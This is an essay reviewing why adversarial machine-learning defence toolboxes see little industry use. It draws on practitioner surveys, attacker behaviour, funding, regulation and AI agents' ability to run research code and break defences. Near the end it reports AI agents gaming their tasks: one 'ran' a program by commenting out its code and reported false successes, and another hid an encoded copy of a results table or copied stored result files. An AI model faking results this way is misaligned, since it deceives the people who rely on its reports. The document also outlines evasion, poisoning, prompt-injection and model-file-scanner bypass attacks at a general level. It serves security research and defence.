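Many of the dismissals are reasonable. A hospital firm that trains only on its own clinical studies is less exposed to poisoning than a company that trains on public uploads. Other dismissals rest on a misunderstanding. For example, five of the people who dismissed evasion pointed to the quality of their training data, which an evasion attack doesn't alter.

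### What 21 practitioners said was in the way

In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies don't defend their models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and didn't mention security in the advertisement. This avoids the main bias in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues. Nearly half the participants didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and some confused it with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing artificial data. Only one had ever put a defence in place.

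The participants mostly learned what their work required, which didn't include adversarial machine learning. Clients and managers, who set project goals, seldom knew about the attacks. Compulsory security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had come across adversarial machine learning in university courses, and each could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Many of the others had learned machine learning from online courses, but nobody had come across the subject in one.

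The remaining sources were research papers, and blogs and podcasts that people found by chance. Mink and colleagues conclude that material on the subject is still largely confined to papers, which their participants found hard to use. One guessed that perhaps one practitioner in ten can read them. Another had to read a paper three or four times because it presented an advanced idea without first explaining its purpose. The blogs and podcasts were easier to follow, but they concentrated on attacks and offered little advice on what to do about them. Participants normally asked colleagues for help with difficult papers, but only one, who worked for a defence contractor, had colleagues who specialised in machine learning security.

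Participants also had difficulty assessing the risk. One had tested a model against such attacks before release, and nobody monitored a running model for them. They did look for weaknesses in other ways. One used an informal kind of red-teaming, offering colleagues a treat for finding an input that broke the model. This can uncover odd failures, but people trying whatever comes to mind are unlikely to find the small, precise changes that a gradient-based search finds.

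Even those who had heard of the attacks sometimes misjudged who could carry them out. One participant, whose firm offered its models to customers through an online interface, believed that an attacker would have to get deep into the firm's servers to make adversarial examples, but a black-box attack needs only the interface. Another, whose clients could query models trained on sensitive financial data, relied on the firm's security team to stop an attacker first. That team guards against intruders, but a client can extract private data through ordinary queries without breaking in.

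In most of the companies, nobody had the job of protecting the models. Data engineers didn't know what the data scientists were going to build, the data scientists didn't know how the data had been collected, and the security team worked separately from both. This separation matters particularly for poisoning, which enters with the data and causes harm only once the model is in use. One participant removed private information from data without being asked. Others thought security was the job of programmers, the IT department or the company's owner.

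Defences also take time and money, and they reduce accuracy. One participant said that short projects left no time or energy for them. The defence contractor's employee estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, costing millions of dollars a year. Another participant said that a bank would accept no loss of accuracy, because less accurate predictions lose money.

When Mink and colleagues asked participants how they would implement a defence, many said they would look for a ready-made package or a function from their cloud provider. None of them knew of any such tool, so they had never reached the stage where a toolbox's settings could put them off. ART had been available since 2018 and would have provided much of what they wanted. One participant thought word would spread if TensorFlow mentioned the subject, but Kumar and colleagues had noted in 2020 that TensorFlow's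 security guidance already linked to CleverHans.

The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common they are, which Mink and colleagues deliberately didn't try to measure. Freelancers on one platform may also differ from other practitioners. Several participants forecast sales or property values from a client's own records, and an outsider would have trouble reaching such a model and little reason to try. Doing nothing may have been right for these participants, even if they didn't know about the attacks.

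### Evidence since 2023

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes practitioners' awareness as generally low, but it relies on the earlier studies, including the one by Boenisch and colleagues, so it doesn't show that awareness has stayed low.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (February 2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, collected new answers, but from only 12 professionals. They report that people with a cybersecurity background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no difference. They recruited partly at a conference in March 2023, so some of the answers may be nearly as old as those Mink and colleagues collected.

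The reported link doesn't survive a closer look. What Kakkad and colleagues call concern is, in their data, a rating of how relevant security is to machine learning:

| Education in cybersecurity | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No (5 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Most of those who chose the highest rating had no such education, so the difference runs, if anything, the other way.

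The statistics have a separate problem. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the one observed. Suppose that education has nothing to do with the answers. Then the seven educated people are in effect a random draw from the 12, and the probability of exactly this table is

C(4,1) · C(7,6) · C(1,0) / C(12,7) = 28/792 ≈ 0.035,

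where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Kakkad and colleagues stop there and treat 0.035 as significant. The test also requires adding the probabilities of the three less likely tables, which brings the total to 57/792, or about 0.07. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05. For years of experience in cybersecurity, they report 0.017, but the full sum is about 0.80, which is no sign of a link at all.

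These studies also provide little information about the security of language models. Practitioners took part in nearly all of them before chatbots became common at work, and the questions were mainly about training data and classifiers. An engineer who has never heard of an evasion attack may well have tried to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules, so the older figures could badly underestimate what people now know about jailbreaks.

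### From knowing about a tool to using it

The researchers in these surveys and interviews didn't give practitioners a toolbox and watch them test a model, so the results don't show how many would succeed. Research on other security software suggests that a tool's design matters. Mink and colleagues cite experiments with cryptographic libraries in which poor documentation and a lack of code examples made developers' programs less secure. In a study of Python developers that Boenisch and colleagues describe, each additional year of experience made developers about 10% more likely to write a working program, but only about 5% more likely to write a secure one.

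Kakkad and colleagues' second experiment was closer to a practical test. Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University attempted "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that reveal a code when solved. Ten of the students specialised in information security, two in artificial intelligence, and 14 had used such puzzles before. In the first challenge, they typed in sentences to train a small text classifier until it was at least 80% confident in all six product categories. Twelve students succeeded.

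The second challenge was a poisoning attack, in which the students had to feed a bakery's chatbot misleading sentences until it misidentified the best-selling cookie. None managed it in the 15 minutes allowed, although just over half said the time was sufficient. This is some evidence that skill in ordinary security doesn't transfer immediately to attacks on models. But 15 minutes is very little for a new kind of problem, and the students worked through a website rather than with a toolbox that would have supplied the attack.

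A proper trial of a toolbox would also have to check the results, not just count who finished, because a misconfigured attack still runs to completion.

### The case for ignoring these attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) offers a different explanation for low use: practitioners give these attacks low priority because actual attackers have easier methods. Four of the paper's six authors worked in industry.

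On Facebook, for example, someone who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past four layers of spam defences. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, using the image classifiers that researchers usually attack. A black-box attack that needs hundreds of queries in a short time looks like automation, so the first layer is likely to stop it. A blocked attacker also can't tell which layer stopped them, so they don't know what to change.

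The 100 evasive phishing pages described earlier are the main evidence of what attackers do. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. They removed both the name and the logo on six pages. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone used gradients to produce these pages, but acknowledge they can't rule it out.

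They also searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples, but these searches found no sign of anything on that scale.

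The reason may be cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not finding an adversarial example. Since many simpler attacks already get past detectors, Berlin saw little reason to prioritize adversarial examples.

Apruzzese and colleagues want defenders to reason in the same way. Defenders would estimate how likely an attack is from its cost and benefit to the attacker, combine that likelihood with the potential damage to get the risk, and add a defence only if the risk justifies the cost of the defence. Doctoring a stop sign would be a moderate risk under this scheme, because it brings the attacker little profit but could kill someone. Whether to defend against it would then depend on how much the defence costs.

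They think research on powerful attackers has drifted away from practice, though they don't conclude that it is pointless. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on a real system. Toolboxes that collect methods from this literature will tend to have the same gaps.

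### How good is the evidence about attackers?

The argument is persuasive about spam and phishing, but the phishing sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A well-made adversarial example would make the detector confidently classify the page as harmless, so it would never have reached the analysts. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but provides little evidence of how often sophisticated attacks succeed unnoticed.

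The incident database has a similar weakness, because companies can only report attacks they notice. Mink and colleagues interviewed practitioners, and none of them monitored their models for these attacks. A keyword search also misses reports written in everyday language.

Some attacks on machine learning systems have been confirmed. Mink and colleagues list attackers who poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that harmless files appeared malicious, and others who deceived Ant Group's facial recognition to impersonate people in financial systems. They also include Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to produce discriminatory messages.

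Grosse and colleagues come closest to measuring how often attacks happen. Of their 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself, three cases of evasion and two of poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were errors by self-driving vehicles, and respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In one poisoning case, people hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. That attack took no technical skill, and a test that perturbs pixels would not have revealed it.

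A participant in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues had seen many criminals, who probably did not know that the research field existed, exploit gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud. This supports what Apruzzese and colleagues say about attackers' methods, but it is a poor reason for a company to ignore the security of its model. If attackers blur logos and crop images, the company should test its model on images altered in those ways before testing it against gradient attacks.

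Automation can also reduce the human effort that sophisticated attacks require. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The winning team, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries, but they took until the last of the 42 days and relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. The fourth-placed team also defeated every detector on every page, using 9,982 largely automated queries and probably much less human effort. It ranked lower only because the rules rewarded using fewer queries. Against a real system that doesn't limit queries, the automated approach may take less effort overall.

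### Skill, time, responsibility and need

Whether an organisation uses these tools seems to depend a good deal on need, and those that regularly face attackers apparently find the people and the money. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations had more protective measures in place if they had already suffered an incident, expected one, or had used models in production for longer. Size made no significant difference, although large companies can more easily spare the staff. The measures included documentation and emergency plans, so this isn't direct evidence about toolboxes. The defence contractor's employee, whose colleagues included specialists, told Mink and colleagues about seeing such attacks all the time.

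However, practitioners need some knowledge of attacks to judge whether they need defenses, so their view that an attack is irrelevant is weak evidence if they don't know how it works. The participant who felt safe did so because they mistakenly thought that adversarial examples required access to the firm's servers. Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them. This doesn't prove that teaching people would change their minds, because concern may have led them to learn about the subject.

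Unclear responsibility may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Boenisch and colleagues describe experiments in which computer science students used significantly more security measures only when someone explicitly told them to. Students who knew about secure practices didn't always follow them. A manager who assigns one person to test the model before release might therefore achieve more than a training course for the whole team.

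Lack of time is a better reason for not defending a model than for not testing it, since a test may take only a few days. Unlike adversarial training, a test also leaves the model unchanged, so the bank that refuses to give up any accuracy could still find out how easily its model can be fooled. It might then decide to limit queries or have a person review large transactions.

The road-sign engineer has already overcome most of these obstacles. A customer wants evidence, so there is a reason to run the test and someone responsible for it, and the engineer has found the toolboxes. The engineer still needs the skill to choose a suitable attack and set it up correctly. Most practitioners in these studies never got far enough to need that skill.

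## How does a prototype become software that ordinary engineers can use?

Someone has to pay for work that isn't needed to publish a paper, such as writing installers, guides and tests and fixing the software for years. For conventional models, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and a software foundation have each paid for some of this work, mostly by building on ART. The resulting tools are easier to start using than a research library, but users still have to choose a threat model and judge whether the score is meaningful. Scanners that look for malicious code in model files require neither, and they have reached ordinary users much more easily.

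### Simpler interfaces

Microsoft released Counterfit on 3 May 2021, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021). Counterfit began as a set of scripts that each attacked one model. Microsoft turned them into a general tool because it needed to test its own AI services.

The first version contained no new attacks. It was a command-line program that called ART and TextAttack, with commands modelled on Metasploit, which many professional security testers already know. The same functions work from Python. The example on the project's page, Microsoft's *Counterfit*, is roughly this:

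```
target = CreditFraud()
target.load()
attack = build_attack(target, "hop_skip_jump")
results = run_attack(attack)
```

The example uses HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, without setting a norm, budget or number of steps, because Counterfit fills these in. Microsoft also suggests letting the program pick settings at random. That works better for a red team, which needs only one successful attack, than for the road-sign engineer, who has to rely on the score.

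The engineer would still have to write the code that connects the road-sign model to Counterfit and check that each attack accepts images. HopSkipJump, for example, works on images and tables but not on text.

Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) describes a December 2021 update to Counterfit that added model extraction, privacy attacks and ordinary image edits, such as blurring, cropping and pasting emoji over a picture. These edits are simpler than gradient attacks, but they may be the most realistic tests in Counterfit for many companies, because the phishing criminals studied by Apruzzese and colleagues also used blurring and cropping.

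Microsoft said its red team used Counterfit routinely and that organisations of all sizes had downloaded it. Interest later faded, from 454 new GitHub stars in 2021 to 83 in 2025, according to Owotogbe and colleagues, who classed the tool as inactive in January 2026. The installation instructions still specify Python 3.8, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2024, and describe running Counterfit directly on Windows or macOS as a work in progress. Microsoft (2024) still considered Counterfit useful for conventional models, but by then the company had built PyRIT for generative AI.

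A program like Counterfit is also fragile. Counterfit depends on ART, TextAttack and their dependencies, so a change in any of them can break it. Seven people had contributed to it by January 2026, compared with 109 for ART.

*AdvSecureNet* (Catal and Günther, 2024) describes a PyTorch toolkit from the University of Zurich that adds configuration files to a command line. The engineer lists the model, attack and settings in a text file, and can rerun the same test later or send the file to a customer. This makes tests easier to reproduce, but if the file has the wrong ε, every rerun will repeat the error.

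AdvSecureNet can also spread work over several graphics processors. Its 20-step PGD attack on a standard set of small photographs took 3.5 minutes on one processor and 1.8 minutes on seven, while ART took 11 minutes on one. Adversarial training on ImageNet ran 7.3 times faster on four processors than on one, which is surprising because four processors normally can't do more than four times the work of one. Something else, such as a shortage of memory, probably slowed the single-processor run.

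Catal and Günther report thorough tests, documentation and automatic code checks, so the toolkit meets several standards that most research code misses. In June 2024 it had eight attacks, two defences, one contributor and two GitHub stars. Good engineering evidently doesn't attract users by itself, although the toolkit was very new when they counted.

### DARPA and the Pentagon

DARPA (2021), the US military's research agency, describes the early ART as an "academic-to-academic sharing platform". IBM had also meant it for developers, so the phrase is better read as DARPA's view of how ready the library was. Under its GARD programme, DARPA paid IBM and others to turn ART into a standard users could rely on, with added datasets and evaluation methods. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme "made it better".

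The programme also produced three public resources around ART:

| Resource | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Armory | A test platform that runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios |
| APRICOT | Data for studying how well physical adversarial patches fool object detectors |
| Google Research's self-study repository | Defences with known faults, on which people can practise finding mistakes |

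The practice defences teach the expertise that other tools are designed to make unnecessary. According to DARPA, researchers often believed a defence worked against many attacks, then found that it failed after a minor change.

GARD mainly served people who develop and evaluate defences. A later Pentagon programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), is for test engineers in the armed forces, who may know little about machine learning. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists testers' lack of knowledge among the main problems. It sets the aim of getting testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution", but doesn't explain how to measure that. The missing 10–20% would be the most important part if it included noticing that an attack has failed.

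As part of JATIC, CDAO paid IBM to develop HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* lists what it adds to ART:

| Addition | What it saves the test engineer |
|---|---|
| A selected subset of ART's methods | Choosing among dozens of attacks |
| MAITE, shared rules for how tools exchange models, data and results | Writing a new connection for every tool |
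| Metadata about each assessment | Working out later how someone ran the test |
| Guides and worked examples | Learning from research papers |
| A graphical front end | Writing much of the code |

Safety's *Heart-library* reproduces the change notes for six releases of HEART, from 0.4.0 to 0.5.0, which show what "hardened" means in practice. Only the first release added attacks. The rest of the work would not make a research paper, but it determines whether people outside the project can run the software. It consisted of adapting HEART to new versions of MAITE, supporting a newer version of Python, replacing libraries with known security flaws, adding automatic type checks and rewriting the examples.

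HEART would partly suit the road-sign engineer. JATIC began with image classification and object detection, and version 0.4.0 of HEART added a black-box patch attack, which is similar to putting a sticker on a sign. According to the *heart-library* page, anyone can install HEART under an MIT licence. But IBM chose the subset for military uses, so the engineer would have to check whether it includes the right attack for a road sign.

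It is harder to say how many people use HEART. IBM's *DoD Tutorial* follows Amelia, a fictional defence developer who finds HEART through the JATIC website. Her example shows the kind of user IBM had in mind, but it is not evidence of real demand.

Funding from a single customer gave HEART a clear purpose but also leaves it vulnerable if that customer's priorities change. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. According to the announcement, reproduced in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the 'AI / ML' Category*, existing programmes will continue.

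### Shared governance

IBM gave ART to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's body for AI and data projects, in June 2020. The foundation later promoted it from "incubation" to "graduate", its level for mature projects, because ART was widely adopted, had contributions from several organisations and had documented rules for running the project. LF AI & Data dates the promotion to December 2021, while Owotogbe and colleagues date it to February 2022. ART also gained the right to a voting seat on the foundation's technical council.

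In return, the foundation provided legal services, marketing, event coordination and programme management. These services did not include programming, so IBM employees, volunteers or people funded by government contracts still have to write and check the code.

The number of proposed code changes that ART's developers closed each year, whether they accepted or rejected them, gives some idea of what happened next:

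| Year | Proposals closed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 99 |
| 2020 | 285 |
| 2021 | 296 |
| 2022 | 247 |
| 2023 | 165 |
| 2024 | 60 |

Activity on ART was highest around the time it moved to the foundation and had fallen by 80% three years later. Owotogbe and colleagues also give zero for 2025, but they do so for every tool, so their data probably stop earlier. These figures don't support the idea that joining a foundation keeps development going, but they don't show that the move caused the decline either. A mature library may need fewer changes, and activity might have fallen further without the foundation. ART was still one of only five active tools out of 28 in January 2026.

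The number of contributors to ART is also uncertain. LF AI & Data reported 343 at graduation, but more than four years later Owotogbe and colleagues counted 109. The foundation presumably included people who helped in ways other than writing code, such as reporting bugs. It also named General Motors, Intel and Microsoft among ART's "contributors and adopters", without separating the two.

Shared governance protects a project against one company's change of plan. If IBM lost interest in ART, other organisations could continue the project under existing rules. The team that relied on Counterfit had no such arrangement when Microsoft turned to generative AI, although Counterfit's open licence still allowed anyone to copy the code and develop it on their own.

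### Public test platforms

In July 2024, the US standards institute NIST released Dioptra, a free platform for running and recording tests of how well a model withstands attack. It is meant for developers and customers, including government agencies and smaller businesses. A toolbox such as ART supplies the attack, while Dioptra stores the model, data and settings, runs the test and keeps the results together so that another person can repeat the test.

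Suppose the road-sign engineer tests five versions of the classifier at four budgets with three attacks. Six months later, it will be hard to remember which settings produced each of the 60 results. Dioptra is good at keeping track of this, but someone still has to choose the attacks and budgets. It is also a platform of several connected services, which takes more work to set up than a Python library, so a spreadsheet is probably enough for one test of one model.

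There is little public evidence of how many organisations use Dioptra. It seems most useful to a laboratory or a large firm that tests many models and already employs someone who understands the attacks.

### Do catalogues reduce the expertise needed?

Users of these tools must all choose the attack themselves, and a catalogue can help them. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published a matrix of threats to machine learning that became MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of the ways intruders break into computer networks.

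*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS and ATT&CK together. For example, an attacker might plant false text in a company's document collection so that a language model reads it and queries a private database. ATLAS covers these steps, while ATT&CK covers the ordinary intrusion around them, such as stealing a password or copying the data out of the network.

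ATLAS helps engineers avoid thinking too narrowly. Microsoft, which published a risk assessment guide alongside its Counterfit update, warned that relying too heavily on academic attacks "oversimplifies the problem in practice" because a company also has to secure its data, suppliers and deployment. The road-sign engineer could go through ATLAS in a day and notice, for example, that a supplier of training images might poison them. ATLAS lists what attackers can do, but the engineer still has to decide which attacks matter for a particular road-sign model.

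Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli's *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge* (2022) presents a catalogue that gives more specific recommendations. They reviewed 860 papers and collected 102 attacks, 65 mitigations and 105 tools in the AI/ML ATT&CK framework, which is separate from MITRE's. Users answer a series of questions on its website. An engineer worried about private training data would choose "steal private information", then information about the training data, then whether a particular record was in it, and finally how much access the attacker has. The website then lists suitable membership inference attacks and tools that can run them.

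Six AI engineers with no security background took part in a test of the framework. Each had to list attacks and mitigations for an object detector in a self-driving car. Three used older taxonomies and the internet, and the other three used only the framework.

| Share of correct answers found | Older taxonomies and internet | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | 75% | 100% |
| Specific attacks | 3% | 39% |
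| Types of mitigation | 69% | 100% |
| Specific mitigations | 5% | 50% |

The difference is large, but each group had only three people, and Fazelnia and colleagues call for further studies. They also don't explain how they compiled the list of correct answers. If they took it from the framework, only the second group had been given the answers. One suitable attack, correctly configured, would also be more useful to an engineer than the names of 39% of the applicable attacks, and nobody in the study ran anything.

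The mitigations are a bigger worry because the framework sorts them by how they work. Adversarial training therefore appears near methods that apply random changes to the input or distil the model into a new one. Adversarial training has resisted attacks fairly well, but attackers have broken prominent defences of the other two kinds. A beginner who follows the questions to the end could choose a defence that fails. The literature search also stopped in 2021, so later attacks are missing.

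Catalogues reduce the knowledge needed to think of possible attacks, which is useful because many practitioners have never heard of these attacks. Catalogues help much less with choosing an attack budget, noticing a masked gradient or judging whether a defence still works.

### Purchases by larger companies

A commercial buyer can supply the support that research groups and foundations can't, and larger companies bought several makers of open AI security tools between 2024 and 2026. In early 2024, Protect AI, which makes the open model-file scanner ModelScan, bought Laiyer AI, the maker of LLM Guard, an open filter for language models. Palo Alto Networks then bought Protect AI in a deal announced in April 2025. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo.

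Promptfoo's open version has remained available so far, with a new release in October 2026. But OpenAI now owns the tool, which is a problem for anyone using it to test OpenAI's models, though they can at least read the code.

An open licence only partly protects users in such a sale. The buyer can't take back code that is already public, but it decides whether to fix that code and may put new features only in the paid product. Users who want more than the buyer provides would have to maintain their own copy.

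Most of these purchases concern language models and model files. ART, Foolbox and CleverHans belong to a foundation or grew out of research groups, so there is no start-up to buy. Low demand among practitioners also gives investors little reason to fund one.

### Why scanners for model files spread more easily

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain hidden code. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. A scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags the file if they call a function that loading a model should not require, such as one that runs operating system commands.

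This began as specialist knowledge too, but the user doesn't need to have it:

| | Scan of a model file | Evasion test |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | The file | The model, its preprocessing, test images and labels |
| What the user decides | Usually nothing | Threat model, norm, budget, attack and number of steps |
| What comes out | The name of a suspicious function | Robust accuracy |
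| What to do about a bad result | Don't open the file | Retrain the model, add other protection or accept the risk |

Scanning model files also fits into work that companies already do, because they check downloaded software for viruses. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, runs a scanner called Picklescan on uploaded files, so many people benefit from it without installing anything or knowing it exists.

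Ease of use doesn't make a scanner reliable. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged. Their makers had put the harmful instructions at the beginning of each file and damaged the rest. Picklescan stopped with an error when it reached the damage, but Python carries out the instructions one at a time, so it would run the harmful ones before reaching the damage.

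*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), an academic study of such scanners, shows that this gap was not isolated. It found 22 ways in which five machine-learning frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them completely. It also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of the attacks that used them. Specialists designed these attacks to get past scanners, so the figures don't measure how many ordinary malicious files get through. A clean scan is still weak evidence of safety, like a clean result from testing with a fixed list of jailbreaks.

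A better remedy than scanning model files is to accept only the safetensors format, which stores the model's numbers and a description of them, with no instructions to run. This removes the risk of malicious code in pickle files, but nobody has found an equivalent remedy for evasion attacks.

Evasion tests could still become simpler if specialists built them for one application at a time. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, propose replacing the usual change to the pixels with a function h that makes only realistic changes:

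maximise L(h(x; δ), y), subject to g(δ) ≤ ε.

Here L is the model's loss, y is the correct label, δ holds the settings of the change and g measures its size. For road signs, h could paste a sticker onto the image, δ could describe the sticker's pattern and position, and g could be its area. A specialist would have to write h only once. An engineer could then choose a limit such as "a sticker covering at most 5% of the sign", and would need to understand road signs but not norms.

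Demetrio and colleagues developed attacks that modify Windows malware without breaking it, for example by adding bytes to a part of the program that Windows ignores. The attacks are in the secml-malware library, and a command-line tool called ToucanStrike runs them. The library was one of the five still active in January 2026. This is a small success, but someone must do the same work again for Android apps, PDF files, road signs and every other application.

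### What laws and standards require

Legal pressure could create the demand that these tools lack, but so far it is rather indirect. The closest thing to a direct requirement is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate". It specifies no particular attack, attack budget or minimum score. A company would struggle to show that its measures work without some kind of test, but it could pass a weak one. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

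The Act is more explicit about the most powerful general-purpose models, including leading language models. Since August 2025, their developers have had to carry out and document adversarial testing. This requirement favours tools such as PyRIT over ART, and applies to a few large companies that already have experts.

The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to a road-sign reader in a car, because the EU regulates vehicles through separate approval rules. When the EU revises those rules, it is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account. The Act does not require a PGD test.

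*Auto-ART* describes ETSI EN 304 223, from 2025, as the first globally applicable European standard for AI cybersecurity, with 13 principles covering five phases of a system's life. One principle is to test and evaluate the system. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract.

A customer can make much more specific demands than any of this. The Pentagon's slides on JATIC include a plan to turn good testing practice into policy, and the same office funds the tools its testers would use. The road-sign engineer's customer could do something similar on a small scale by stating in the contract which stickers, distances and lighting conditions the test must cover, and who will check the attack's settings.

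## Can AI agents supply the missing expertise?

AI agents can supply some of the missing expertise. They are getting good at making research code run and at strengthening attacks, but they sometimes report successes that aren't real. There is also little evidence that they can tell whether a model withstood an attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. An expert who tests a model has to get the code running, design and run a valid test, and judge what the result means for the real system. Researchers have mostly tested agents on running code and searching for attacks, because a program can check the results.

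### Getting research code to run

*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for the volunteers who check artifacts at security conferences. One component reads the paper and the readme file and predicts whether the code will run. An agent then tries to install and run the code in a container by typing commands, reading the error messages and trying again. Another component looks for flaws in the paper's method. The researchers tested the predictor and the agent using the records of Olszewski and colleagues, who had tried to run the same code by hand.

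The agent attempted 311 artifacts. It succeeded with 23 of the 82 (28%) that had run for the human reviewers. It also reported success with 46 that the reviewers had recorded as failures. Some of these successes may be real, because the agent could repair code, while the reviewers counted only code that ran from its own instructions. Others may be false, since in one early run the agent made a program "run" by commenting out all of its code.

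The toolkit's headline accuracy of 72% is slightly lower than the 74% it would have scored by answering "doesn't run" for every paper. Of the 126 papers tested, 33 had code that ran for the reviewers. The predictor and the agent together correctly identified nine of those 33 and 82 of the 93 failures. In a separate test, the predictor saved almost no work, because it passed 124 of 130 papers on to the agent. Three of the six it stopped had working code.

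Heye and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for the agent and an even smaller Llama model for the predictions. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

A newer model did much better at a different task. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes Artisan, an agent that receives a paper, its artifact and one table of results with the numbers blanked out, and has to write a script that regenerates the numbers. Other people can read and rerun the script to check the agent's work. With GPT-5.1, Artisan produced successful scripts for 44 of 60 tables, at an average of 45 cents and 48 minutes each. Of these scripts, 20 skipped some slow steps, for example by starting from stored raw data. An ordinary coding agent with the same model succeeded on 14 tables.

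Baek and Pradel had to stop the agent from copying results instead of computing them. When they showed an early version the real table, it hid an encoded copy in its script, which the script then decoded. In other cases, the agent copied result files that it found in the artifact. Artisan therefore uses a second language model to read each script and reject any that copy results. Without this check, 21 of the 60 final scripts copied stored results, compared with two with it.

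The 60 tables were also relatively easy to reproduce. Baek and Pradel started with 114 software-engineering papers whose artifacts had earned badges. They removed papers whose artifacts didn't use containers, needed a graphics processor or took more than eight hours to reproduce by hand, along with a few others. That left 23. One filter searched the code for words such as "cuda" and "tensorflow", so it would remove most code that attacks neural networks.

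Artisan also had the advantage of automatic feedback after each attempt on which numbers matched the paper. Nobody knows the robust accuracy of the road-sign model in advance, so an agent testing it can't get this kind of feedback. But the engineer could first have the agent reproduce the known score of a public model, then run the same code on the road-sign model.

Judging whether code is fit to reuse is harder for agents than running it. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ArtifactCopilot, an agent that reviews an artifact in fixed stages and recommends a badge. On 60 artifacts, it chose the same badge as human reviewers 71% of the time. It matched their documentation rating for 93% of the artifacts but their reusability rating for only 78%, and it recognised about half of the artifacts they considered reusable. When it rated an artifact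 as working, the reviewers nearly always agreed, so it mostly erred on the side of caution.

Clear written criteria made the coding agent Codex much more accurate. It chose the right badge 39% of the time with only the official badge policy, and 68% of the time with the detailed scoring guide and step-by-step instructions that Wu and colleagues had written. People needed the guide too, since two of the researchers had agreed on the badge for only 54% of a trial set before they clarified the rules. An expert might therefore improve an agent's robustness testing a good deal by writing down how to test a model, though artifact review is a different task.

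### Breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the work of a specialist in adversarial machine learning. The agent receives the code of a published defence and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the defended model misclassifies them. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research repositories and another 24 from Google's self-study course, whose makers rewrote real defences to be easy to analyse.

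| | Exercise defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. A test on tidy code alone would not have shown most of this difference.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, recorded how far each agent got. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 51 research defences:

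| Step | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Put an image in and get the model's scores out | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an attack with many steps work | 11 |

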